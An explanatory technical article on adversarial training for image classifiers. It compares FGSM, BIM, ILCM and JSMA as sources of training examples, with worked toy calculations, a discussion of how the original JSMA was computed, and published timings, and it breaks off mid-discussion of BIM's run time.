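# FGSM, BIM, ILCM and JSMA as sources of training examples in adversarial training: robustness and computational cost

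## What is adversarial training, and what does the inner attack do?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. The trainer runs an attack that slightly alters training inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong, then trains the classifier on these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, with their correct labels, alone or mixed with normal inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed adversarial examples in image classification in 2013, and the changes can be too small for a person to see. Ordinary training gives little protection against them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits in the usual way, and it classified 99.2% of normal test images correctly. One of the simplest attacks, at a strength that a person would notice,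 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

The inner attack is the attack that supplies the training examples in adversarial training. Four early options are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which changes the whole image in one step; the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes many smaller steps; the Iterative Least-likely Class Method (ILCM), which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability; and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which searches for a few influential pixels.

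### The classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the most probable class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) stands for the logits. The classifier computes the logits from x through layers of arithmetic that depend on adjustable weights, written θ.

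Training usually measures how wrong the classifier is on an image x with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

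An attack holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the image's pixel values. Each entry is positive if making that pixel brighter would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the earlier attacks as methods that take the gradients of network training and use them to update the input. Computing one gradient takes one backward pass through the network, and an attack's computation is measured mainly by the number of backward passes.

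Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show this for a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have an average size of m and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction, the score moves by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Goodfellow et al. argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for much the same to happen in them.

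### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and E is the average over images and their labels. The attack carries out the inner maximisation by searching for the permitted change to an image that raises the loss most. Training then carries out the outer minimisation by adjusting the weights so that the loss is low even on the changed images. If the loss were small at the true inner maximum for every image, no permitted change could fool the network on any of them.

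A deep network's loss, as a function of its input, has many separate peaks, and searching exactly for the highest one is far too slow to do inside a training loop. Training uses an attack instead, and the loss that the attack reaches is only a lower bound on the true maximum. FGSM is the crudest approximation because it takes a single step to increase the loss; the iterated attacks take several and reach a higher loss. When the approximation is poor, the training loss can be low even though S contains worse examples that the network has never been trained on. Carlini and Wagner make a related point about testing, that an attack can only put an upper bound on a network's robustness, and the bound is of little use if the attack often fails.

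The choice of inner attack also determines how much computation training takes. FGSM needs one backward pass per image before the weight update can begin. Mądry and colleagues instead trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), which they implemented as BIM started from a random point within the allowed range. They ran it for 40 steps per image on handwritten digits and 7 on small colour photographs.

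To test how close such attacks get to the true maximum loss, the same researchers took five images from each dataset, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and recorded where the loss levelled off. The peaks were far apart, but their heights were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence for their conjecture that an attack using only gradients will not find much better examples than PGD does, though an isolated higher peak could still exist.

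The outer step treats δ as a constant while updating the weights, although changing the weights would also change the best δ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that also lowers the outer objective. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions, since their layers aren't smooth everywhere and the attack finds the maximum only approximately. The adversarial loss still fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained their networks, which is decent evidence that the method works with an attack as strong as theirs.

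### One training step

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the procedure for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images from the training set, with their labels. Their batches held 32 images.
2. Attack some of them, here 16, using the network's current weights.
3. Put the attacked images in place of their originals and leave the other 16 alone. Every image keeps its correct label.
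4. Compute the loss on the mixed batch and update the weights once.

The loop then repeats with a new batch and the updated network. Kurakin and colleagues gave each adversarial example 0.3 times the weight of a normal one, so the adversarial half of the batch supplied about 23% of the total weight. They also chose the size of the allowed change at random for each image, because networks they trained at one fixed size became robust only at that size.

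Other researchers mix normal and attacked images differently. Goodfellow and colleagues train on both versions of each image and weight the two losses equally. The CleverHans software library uses the same rule, according to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016). Mądry and colleagues train on attacked images alone. Results from these set-ups are therefore not strictly comparable, even when the inner attack is the same.

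All of these procedures generate examples online, meaning that they rerun the attack against the current network at each step. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the supply of examples has to keep up with the current version of the model. In offline generation, the trainer instead attacks a finished network once, stores the resulting images and trains on them. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) describe an offline procedure in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, the paper that compares FGSM, BIM and ILCM as sources of training examples. They crafted adversarial examples on trained networks, then fine-tuned those networks on an equal mix of normal and adversarial images.

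Offline generation takes much less computation than online generation. Over 100 passes through the data, it runs one attack on each image instead of 100. The drawback is that the stored examples approximate the inner maximum of the min-max formula for the old weights. Once the weights change, the network may classify all the stored images correctly while new adversarial examples lie close by. A poor result from offline training may thus be due as much to outdated examples as to the attack that made them.

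### Targets and limits

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. FGSM and BIM are usually untargeted, while ILCM and JSMA are targeted. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains that BIM raises the loss on the true label, whereas ILCM lowers the loss on the target label. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the successful result closest to the original image. In adversarial training, the altered image goes into the batch with its true label, whichever class the attack targeted.

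The attacks differ as well in the set S, in what counts as a small change. FGSM, BIM and ILCM work under an l∞ limit. The l∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value,

‖x − x′‖∞ = max(|x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ|),

so a limit of ε lets the attack alter every pixel in the image, provided that none moves by more than ε. JSMA works with the l0 distance, which counts how many pixels differ and ignores by how much. On handwritten digits, Papernot and McDaniel's team needed to change 4.02% of the input values on average, which comes to about 32 pixels out of 784, but those pixels could change drastically. An l∞ example tends to look like faint noise over the whole picture and an l0 example like a scatter of specks. Neither distance contains the other: a picture with 32 pixels flipped from black to white is far outside any small l∞ limit, and a picture with faint noise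 everywhere is far outside any small l0 limit. A network trained against one kind of change has seen little of the other.

Each pixel in a colour image holds three values, so counting changed pixels requires a rule. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three values differs, but they relax this rule when comparing with attacks that treat the colours separately. They also note that no such distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

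### The two datasets and the size of ε

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier receives 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, dogs and ships. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. MNIST normally has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, but Pang and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 figures for both datasets.

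The digits are the easier of the two to defend, by a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that an MNIST image is close to binary, since each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digit after quite large changes in brightness. Even so, Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could read.

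Papers state ε on different scales, so their settings are easy to misread. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and some authors give ε in these grey levels. Others rescale the pixels to run from 0 to 1, and Pang and colleagues rescale them to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Both of these ranges have a width of 1, so multiplying ε by 255 converts it to grey levels.

| ε on a range of width 1 | Grey levels out of 255 | Where it occurs |
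|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
| 0.04 | about 10 | Pang and colleagues, both datasets |
| 0.12 | about 31 | Pang and colleagues, both datasets |
| 0.20 | 51 | Pang and colleagues, both datasets |
| 0.30 | about 77 | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST |

Pang and colleagues say that people can usually see noise above 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Two of their three values of ε are well above that, and on CIFAR-10 even the smallest exceeds the 8 grey levels that Mądry and colleagues used. For FGSM, BIM and ILCM, ε is the l∞ limit. For JSMA, it is the amount added to each pixel the attack selects and does not affect how many pixels it selects, so attacks with the same ε are not necessarily equally strong.

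### Where the four attacks came from

The four attacks were introduced within about two years, for different purposes. Szegedy's team had already tried training on adversarial examples, but their attack solved an optimisation problem for every image, which was too slow for them to experiment much. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 partly to remove that obstacle. Papernot and McDaniel's team published JSMA in 2015 to steer a network to a chosen wrong class while changing few input values. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced BIM and ILCM to test whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They added ILCM because ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They considered untargeted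 methods sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten quite distinct classes.

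## How does each of the four attacks make an adversarial example?

The arithmetic behind all four attacks is short enough to do by hand on a toy classifier, so the same one accompanies each algorithm below. Its "image" has four pixels with values between 0 and 1, and it computes the logits of three classes as weighted sums of those pixels, Z = W·x, with these weights:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
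|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Class 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Class 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The input is x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and its true class is 1. The logit of class 1 is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.8, and the logits of classes 2 and 3 are 1.1 and −0.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.626, 0.311 and 0.063, so the classifier is correct and its loss is −log 0.626 = 0.47. The derivatives of the logits are the weights in the table, whereas in a real network they vary from one image to the next.

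### FGSM: one step

The Fast Gradient Sign Method has a one-line formula:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x* is the altered image, y the true label, ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε the l∞ limit. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0.

1. Compute the loss of the image under its true label.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient for every pixel.
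3. Add ε to each pixel whose gradient is positive and subtract ε from each pixel whose gradient is negative.
4. Cut back any pixel that has left the valid range of brightness.

Goodfellow and colleagues derive the formula by treating the loss near x as a linear function of the pixels. If the gradient is g, a small change δ raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. Each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so each term is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). A pixel with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as the most influential one, because the l∞ limit applies to each pixel separately.

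For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this reasoning is exact, and FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of normal images and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the straight line is only an approximation, and a full step of ε may go beyond the region where it is accurate. The attack still often works. At the same ε, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images made from the MNIST test set.

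On the toy classifier, the gradient of the loss is the average of the three weight rows, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the true class's row. This gives (0.185, −1.059, 0.437, −0.499), so the signs are (+, −, +, −). With ε = 0.1, the attack produces (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4), whose logits are 1.6, 1.5 and −0.2. The attack fails because class 1 still has the highest logit. With ε = 0.2, it produces (0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3), whose logits are 1.4, 1.9 and 0.1, and the classifier predicts class 2. Class 1's logit starts 0.7 above class 2's and the difference shrinks by 6ε, so any ε above about 0.117 changes the prediction.

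Kurakin and colleagues note that none of the methods they describe, including FGSM, guarantees a misclassification, but they call every output an adversarial image. A training loop that attacks part of each batch will normally also keep the images that the model still classifies correctly. These images have some use in training, since the failed attack at ε = 0.1 raised the toy classifier's loss from 0.47 to 0.73.

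### BIM: the same step, repeated

The Basic Iterative Method divides the step into r smaller ones and recomputes the gradient before each. In the form that Pang and colleagues use, it starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xᵢ = clip(xᵢ₋₁ + (ε/r) · sign(∇L(xᵢ₋₁, y)))

for i = 1 to r, where the gradient is again taken with respect to the pixels. The clip function returns any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues, who work in grey levels, define it as

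clip(x′) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}},

which enforces both the limit of ε around the original pixel and the valid range from 0 to 255.

In the original version, Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten steps for ε = 8. Ten steps could carry a pixel two levels past the limit, so clipping is needed to keep it within ε. The extra steps also let a pixel that takes one step in the wrong direction still reach the limit. With r steps of ε/r, a pixel can never move more than ε in total, so clipping only affects pixels that would leave the valid range. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) accordingly describes the clip function as keeping the image in its domain. A pixel that takes one of ten such steps in the wrong direction finishes at 0.8ε,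 short of the limit. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses different notation, with ε for the size of a single BIM step and ξ for the limit.

If no gradient sign changes between steps, r steps of ε/r add up to exactly one FGSM step. This happens on the toy classifier with ε = 0.2 and r = 2. The first step leads to (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4), where the gradient is (0.277, −1.471, 0.597, −0.677). Every entry has grown in magnitude, but the signs have not changed, so the second step ends at (0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3), the same point that FGSM reached in one step.

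Only pixel 1's gradient could have changed sign. It equals the probability of class 2 minus twice the probability of class 3, so it would turn negative if class 3 became more than half as probable as class 2. The other three gradients keep their signs as long as class 1 is the true class. In a deep network, signs have many more chances to change, and BIM improves on FGSM only where they do.

Kurakin and colleagues describe the resulting changes as finer than FGSM's and less destructive to the picture at large ε. They also seem more fragile. Wiyatno and colleagues report that FGSM images survived printing best and images made with the least-likely-class method worst.

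### ILCM: steps towards the least likely class

The Iterative Least-likely Class Method first picks its target from the network's probabilities for the original image:

y_LL = the class y with the smallest p(y|x)

It then runs the BIM loop with this class in the loss and a minus sign in front of the step:

xᵢ = clip(xᵢ₋₁ − (ε/r) · sign(∇L(xᵢ₋₁, y_LL)))

Lowering the loss for y_LL is the same as raising the log-probability of y_LL. This target class stays fixed while the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues expect the target to be very unlike the true class when the classifier is well trained, so an image of a dog might be misclassified as an airplane.

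ILCM's formula does not use the true label. Pang and colleagues note in their 2017 paper on detection that ILCM can therefore avoid label leaking, in which an attack that uses the true label leaves a pattern from which the network can infer the label.

For the toy image, the least likely class is 3. The gradient of the loss for class 3 is (2.19, 0.94, −1.56, 2.50). ILCM moves against this gradient, so it lowers pixels 1, 2 and 4 and raises pixel 3. Two steps of 0.1 produce the image (0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3). Its logits are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.5, so the model classifies it as class 2 even though the attack targeted class 3.

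ILCM and BIM end at the same values for three of the four pixels, but ILCM lowers pixel 1 to 0.3 while BIM raises it to 0.7. Raising pixel 1 makes class 2, the nearest wrong class, more likely and class 3 less likely. By lowering it, ILCM increases the probability of class 3 from 0.063 to 0.224 but reduces the probability of class 1 less than it could. The loss on the true label ends at 1.00, compared with 1.07 for FGSM and BIM at the same ε. ILCM would need an ε just above 0.32 to reach class 3 along this path.

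As a targeted attack this run was a failure, but the output still fools the classifier and so is usable for adversarial training.

### JSMA: a search for influential pixels

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack leaves most pixels unchanged, so it must first rank them to choose which to change. It ranks them using the Jacobian, the table of derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ of every class output j with respect to every pixel i. For an MNIST network, this table has 10 × 784 entries. Papernot and colleagues stress that these are derivatives of the network's outputs, whereas the other attacks differentiate the loss.

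For a target class t, the attack condenses each pixel's column of the table into two numbers:

αᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect of pixel i on the target class

βᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, its effect on all the other classes added together

The saliency map then gives the pixel a score:

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0; otherwise αᵢ · |βᵢ|

A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. The corresponding score for darkening reverses both inequalities.

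Papernot and colleagues found the one-pixel map too strict, since very few pixels meet both conditions. Their image attack therefore scores pairs of pixels. It adds the two α values and the two β values, and accepts the pair if the α sum is positive and the β sum is negative. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first fails alone because its β is slightly positive, and the second because its α is slightly negative. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes. Larger groups would loosen the test further, but the number of combinations to check rises steeply with group size.

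The full attack is a loop.

1. Choose a target class t other than the true class, and put every pixel in the search set.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
3. Score every pair of pixels in the search set and take the best one.
4. Add θ to both pixels. Drop a pixel from the search set once it reaches 0 or 1.
5. Classify the altered image. Stop if the answer is t, if the number of rounds has reached its cap, or if the search set is empty. Otherwise return to the second step.

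The search is greedy and never reverses a change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Papernot and colleagues set θ = +1, which raises each chosen pixel to full brightness in one step. They chose this value because smaller or negative steps required changing more pixels. They capped the altered pixels at 14.5% of the image, which at two pixels per round allows 56 rounds and 112 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. With these settings, the attack reached its target 97.1% of the time, compared with 64.7% when it darkened pixels with θ = −1.

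The cap also helps keep the original label correct to human viewers, which matters when the altered digit becomes a training example. Online participants correctly identified about 95% of unaltered digits, 90% of digits with less than 14.29% of their pixels (112 pixels) altered, and 71% of digits altered beyond that threshold.

### Where the toy attack goes wrong

If JSMA targets class 2 on the toy classifier and uses logits as the class outputs, each α is a weight of class 2, and each β is the sum of the weights of classes 1 and 3.

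| Pixels | α | β | Result for brightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | score 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | rejected |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | rejected |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | score 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | rejected |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | rejected |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | −1 | score 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 4 | rejected |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 1 | rejected |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | rejected |

No single pixel has a positive score, so the one-pixel attack cannot select a pixel to change. Changing pixel 1 strongly raises the target class's output but leaves the other classes' total unchanged, while changing pixel 4 lowers that total without raising the target's output. Together the two pixels have both effects, and they are the only pair that qualifies.

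Raising both pixels to 1 gives (1, 0.4, 0.5, 1), with logits 2.8, 2.1 and −2.0. The classifier still predicts class 1, and the class 1 logit is 0.7 above the class 2 logit, the same as at the start. The two remaining pixels don't form a valid pair, so the attack fails.

The flaw is in β, which sums the logit changes of the non-target classes. For each unit of brightness added to pixels 1 and 4, the logit of class 1 rises by 2 and that of class 3 falls by 3. Their sum falls by 1, which meets the map's condition. But class 3 had a probability of only 0.063. To reach class 2, the attack needed to lower the probability of class 1, which instead rose from 0.626 to 0.665.

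Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, make this criticism with an example of their own. They take an image with probabilities of 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2, 0.01 for class 3 and zero for all the others, and aim at class 2. Classes with zero probability can't fall any further, yet their gradients count in the map as much as the gradient of class 1, the only serious rival. Combey and colleagues propose multiplying each rival's derivative by its current probability:

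βᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

where Zⱼ is the logit and Fⱼ the probability of class j. The weights come from the derivative of the target's log-probability,

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ≠ₜ Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ,

in which the sum on the right is the new β. If α is positive and this β is negative, the target's probability must rise with a small enough change, which the original conditions do not ensure.

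For pixels 1 and 4 of the toy image, the weighted β is 0.626 × 2 − 0.063 × 3 = 1.06, which is positive, so the new map rejects the pair. It also rejects every other pair, because all four pixels have a positive weighted β. Here the correction prevents a wasted change but doesn't find a better one, although Combey and colleagues found their weighted attacks faster than JSMA on real images.

However, the toy image is not robust. Under the darkening map, pixel 2 qualifies by itself, with α = −1 and β = 2. Setting it to 0 gives logits of 1.0, 1.5 and −0.5, so the classifier predicts class 2. This adversarial example changes just one pixel, but an attack that only brightens pixels cannot find it.

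### Did the original JSMA use logits or probabilities?

Later papers differ on whether the original JSMA used logits or softmax probabilities. Carlini and Wagner state that it used logits and that its inventors switched to softmax probabilities when they attacked networks defended by defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened labels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, describe the original as using probabilities and credit the logit version to Carlini and Wagner.

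In their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues write their formulas with F, the vector of class probabilities, but their implementation computes the derivatives from the logits. These are the outputs of the last hidden layer, which has ten neurons, one per digit, and feeds the softmax. Papernot and colleagues use the logits because softmax makes the derivatives extreme, and they report better results without it.

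The paper's argument for pairs also makes sense only with logits. Probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in the target's probability is matched by an equal total decrease in the other classes, and β is exactly −α. The two conditions in the map then become one, and the score is α². A pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1, as in the paper's example, would be impossible.

The choice between probabilities and logits can decide whether the attack works. On the toy image, the derivatives of the probability of class 2 are (0.253, −0.604, 0.175, −0.156), so pixels 1 and 3 each qualify alone and also form the best pair. Raising both to 1 gives logits of 2.3, 2.6 and 0.0, and the classifier assigns the image to class 2. The attack failed on the same image with the same target when it used logits.

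Wiyatno and Xu found a similar gap on real images. Against networks with no effective defence, both versions of the brightening attack always succeeded. On MNIST, the attack changed an average of 52.0 pixels with logits and 17.9 with probabilities; on CIFAR-10, it changed 42.2 and 15.5. They counted only the easiest target for each image, so the averages would be higher for a target fixed in advance. Papernot and colleagues reported better results with logits, but the two teams used different networks. When Wiyatno and Xu applied strong defensive distillation to the MNIST network, the probabilities became so flat that the attack based on them succeeded 0.1% of the time, while the logit version still succeeded every time.

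Pang and colleagues write the saliency map in its one-pixel form, using F, their symbol for the network's softmax output. As written, their JSMA therefore differs from the one that Papernot and colleagues ran.

### What each attack needs, and what ε controls

| Attack | True label | Target class | Meaning of ε in Pang and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | needed | none | limit on the change to every pixel, used up in one step |
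| BIM | needed | none | the same limit, approached in r steps |
| ILCM | not needed | the network's least likely class | the same limit, approached in r steps |
| JSMA | needed only to rule it out as a target | chosen by the user | amount added to the chosen pixel at each step |

For JSMA, ε serves as θ. A smaller ε makes each change fainter, but it can increase the number of pixels changed, and it does not necessarily limit the total change to any one pixel. Papernot and colleagues keep a pixel in the search set until it reaches the end of its range, so the attack may select it repeatedly. With a step of 0.04, changing one pixel from black to white takes 25 selections. The algorithms of Combey and colleagues remove a pixel or pair after one use, so ε would also limit the total change to each pixel.

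Wiyatno and Xu avoid the ambiguity by setting the two quantities separately, with θ as the step size and ε as a true l∞ limit enforced by clipping, as in BIM. They tried this on a variant of JSMA that can brighten and darken pixels. Full-range steps changed 14.9 pixels per MNIST image on average. Steps of 0.1 with a limit of 0.5 changed 31.5 pixels, but each by less, and the Euclidean distance from the original image fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

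## How long does one example take, and why is JSMA so slow?

On a graphics processor, FGSM, BIM and ILCM each take a few thousandths of a second per image. Published times for JSMA range from about 0.03 to 29 seconds. Pang and colleagues left JSMA out of their adversarial training, saying its slowness would make the training inefficient. Part of the gap comes from the number of operations each algorithm needs, but a larger part seems to come from how researchers programmed and ran JSMA.

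### Counting the work

To compute a gradient, an attack runs a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs from the image, and a backward pass, which carries the derivatives from the outputs back to the pixels. FGSM does this once, and BIM does it r times, once per step. ILCM also does it r times, plus one extra forward pass at the start to find the least likely class. An implementation can avoid the extra pass, because the first step computes the same probabilities. These counts are the same for every image.

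Each round of JSMA starts by computing the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel. A backward pass starts from a single output number, so the full Jacobian takes ten backward passes on a dataset with ten classes. The attack has to recompute it every round because the derivatives change when the image changes. In *TEAM*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) list this recomputation among the drawbacks of earlier attacks.

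The second job is to find the best pair of pixels. An image with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 306,936 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 4,717,056 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Pairs to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | none |
| BIM | r | r | none |
| ILCM | r + 1 | r | none |
| JSMA, per round | 1 | 10 | 306,936 (MNIST) or 4,717,056 (CIFAR-10) |

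The original cap of 56 rounds allows 560 backward passes and about 17 million pair scores for a single digit. Combey and colleagues kept the same number of rounds on CIFAR-10, where it allows about 264 million pair scores. The true totals are slightly lower because the attack drops pixels from the search as it uses them up.

Scoring a pair takes only two additions, a multiplication and two sign checks, so scoring every pair on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 24 million operations per round. One forward pass through Resnet-32, the 32-layer network that Pang and colleagues attacked, takes about 69 million multiplications, and a backward pass takes at least as many. On these two datasets, computing the derivatives therefore takes more work than scoring the pairs, if the code does both efficiently.

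On larger images the balance reverses, because doubling the number of pixels quadruples the number of pairs. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet. Their images had 299 × 299 × 3 values, about 87 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and they estimated that the pair search would take 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) operations per step. When they removed this search, the attack's success rate fell dramatically, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

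The pair search also uses memory, which limits how many images a graphics processor can attack together. A simple program can score all pairs at once by filling an n-by-n table for each image. At four bytes per entry, one table takes about 2.5 megabytes for an MNIST digit and 38 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A batch of 1,000 images would need about 2.5 gigabytes for MNIST or 38 for CIFAR-10, and the code may hold several such tables at once, for the α sums, the β sums and the scores. The Tesla P100 processors in these studies have at most 16 gigabytes. The CleverHans report by Papernot and colleagues confirms that the library's code selects pixels in pairs but does not describe how it stores the scores, so these memory requirements are estimates based on the simple program. Scoring the pairs in smaller blocks would use less memory.

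### The published timings

The most detailed timings come from Pang and colleagues' 2017 paper on detection. They attacked Resnet-32 on Tesla P100 processors and averaged the time per example over MNIST and CIFAR-10. They timed two versions of the network, one trained with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with their own loss, reverse cross-entropy. The table also includes an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which solves an optimisation problem for every image, for comparison with JSMA.

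| Attack | Seconds, ordinary training | Seconds, reverse cross-entropy | Ordinary time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0019 | 0.0024 | 1 |
| BIM | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 1.7 |
| ILCM | 0.0041 | 0.0043 | 2.2 |
| JSMA, at most 100 iterations | 29 | 20 | about 15,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 45 | 55 | about 24,000 |

The 2018 paper by Pang and colleagues, which compares the attacks as sources of training examples, gives rougher figures. On the same network and the same model of processor, it reports less than 0.1 seconds for FGSM, BIM and ILCM and around 5 seconds for JSMA. Alone, these figures show only that JSMA was at least 50 times slower than the others. The 0.1-second limit is consistent with the milliseconds in the earlier table, but the earlier JSMA time was almost six times as long.

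Combey and colleagues report much faster runs. Using the CleverHans implementation on a dual-core laptop, they made nine adversarial MNIST digits in 2 seconds, or 0.22 seconds each. On a P100 GPU, JSMA took 3,964 seconds to attack the first 1,000 MNIST test images one at a time and about 250 seconds in batches of 1,000.

They define run time as the time to attack a set of images "targeting every possible class". If that applies here, each image produced nine examples, and the times per example are 0.44 and 0.03 seconds. If each image produced only one, the times are 4 and 0.25 seconds. Nine examples per image is more plausible, because one per image would make the P100 about 18 times slower than the laptop when working on one image at a time.

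For CIFAR-10, Combey and colleagues give times only for their two weighted variants of JSMA. Generating nine examples took 100 seconds one at a time (about 11 seconds each) and 25 seconds in a batch (about 2.8 seconds each). The original JSMA would probably take longer, because on MNIST it took 1.28 to 1.41 times as long as the variants.

| Measurement | Dataset | Hardware | Seconds per example |
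|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 2017 | average of both | P100 | 29 |
| Pang and colleagues, 2018 | not given separately | P100 | 5 |
| Combey and colleagues, laptop | MNIST | two processor cores | 0.22 |
| Same team, one at a time | MNIST | P100 | 0.44, with nine targets per image |
| Same team, batches of 1,000 | MNIST | P100 | 0.03, with nine targets per image |
| Same team, own variants, one at a time | CIFAR-10 | graphics processor | 11 |
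| Same team, own variants, in a batch | CIFAR-10 | graphics processor | 2.8 |

JSMA is therefore slow but usable on CIFAR-10. Combey and colleagues attacked more than 18,000 CIFAR-10 images with JSMA and with each of their variants.

### Why does BIM take less than twice as long as FGSM?

BIM with ten steps should take about ten times as long as FGSM, based on the number of passes. In the 2017 table, BIM takes only 1.7 times as long. Pang and colleagues do not state how many steps they used, and two explanations fit their figures about equally well.

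The first explanation is that they used very few steps. It assumes that each attack has a fixed overhead, such as the time to move images onto the processor, and that every step takes the same time. BIM took 1.4 milliseconds longer than FGSM. If BIM had two steps, the second step accounts for the whole difference, and the overhead is about 0.5 milliseconds. ILCM's time fits this explanation well. It took 0.8 milliseconds longer than BIM, and its one additional forward pass should take about half as long as a step, or 0.7 milliseconds.

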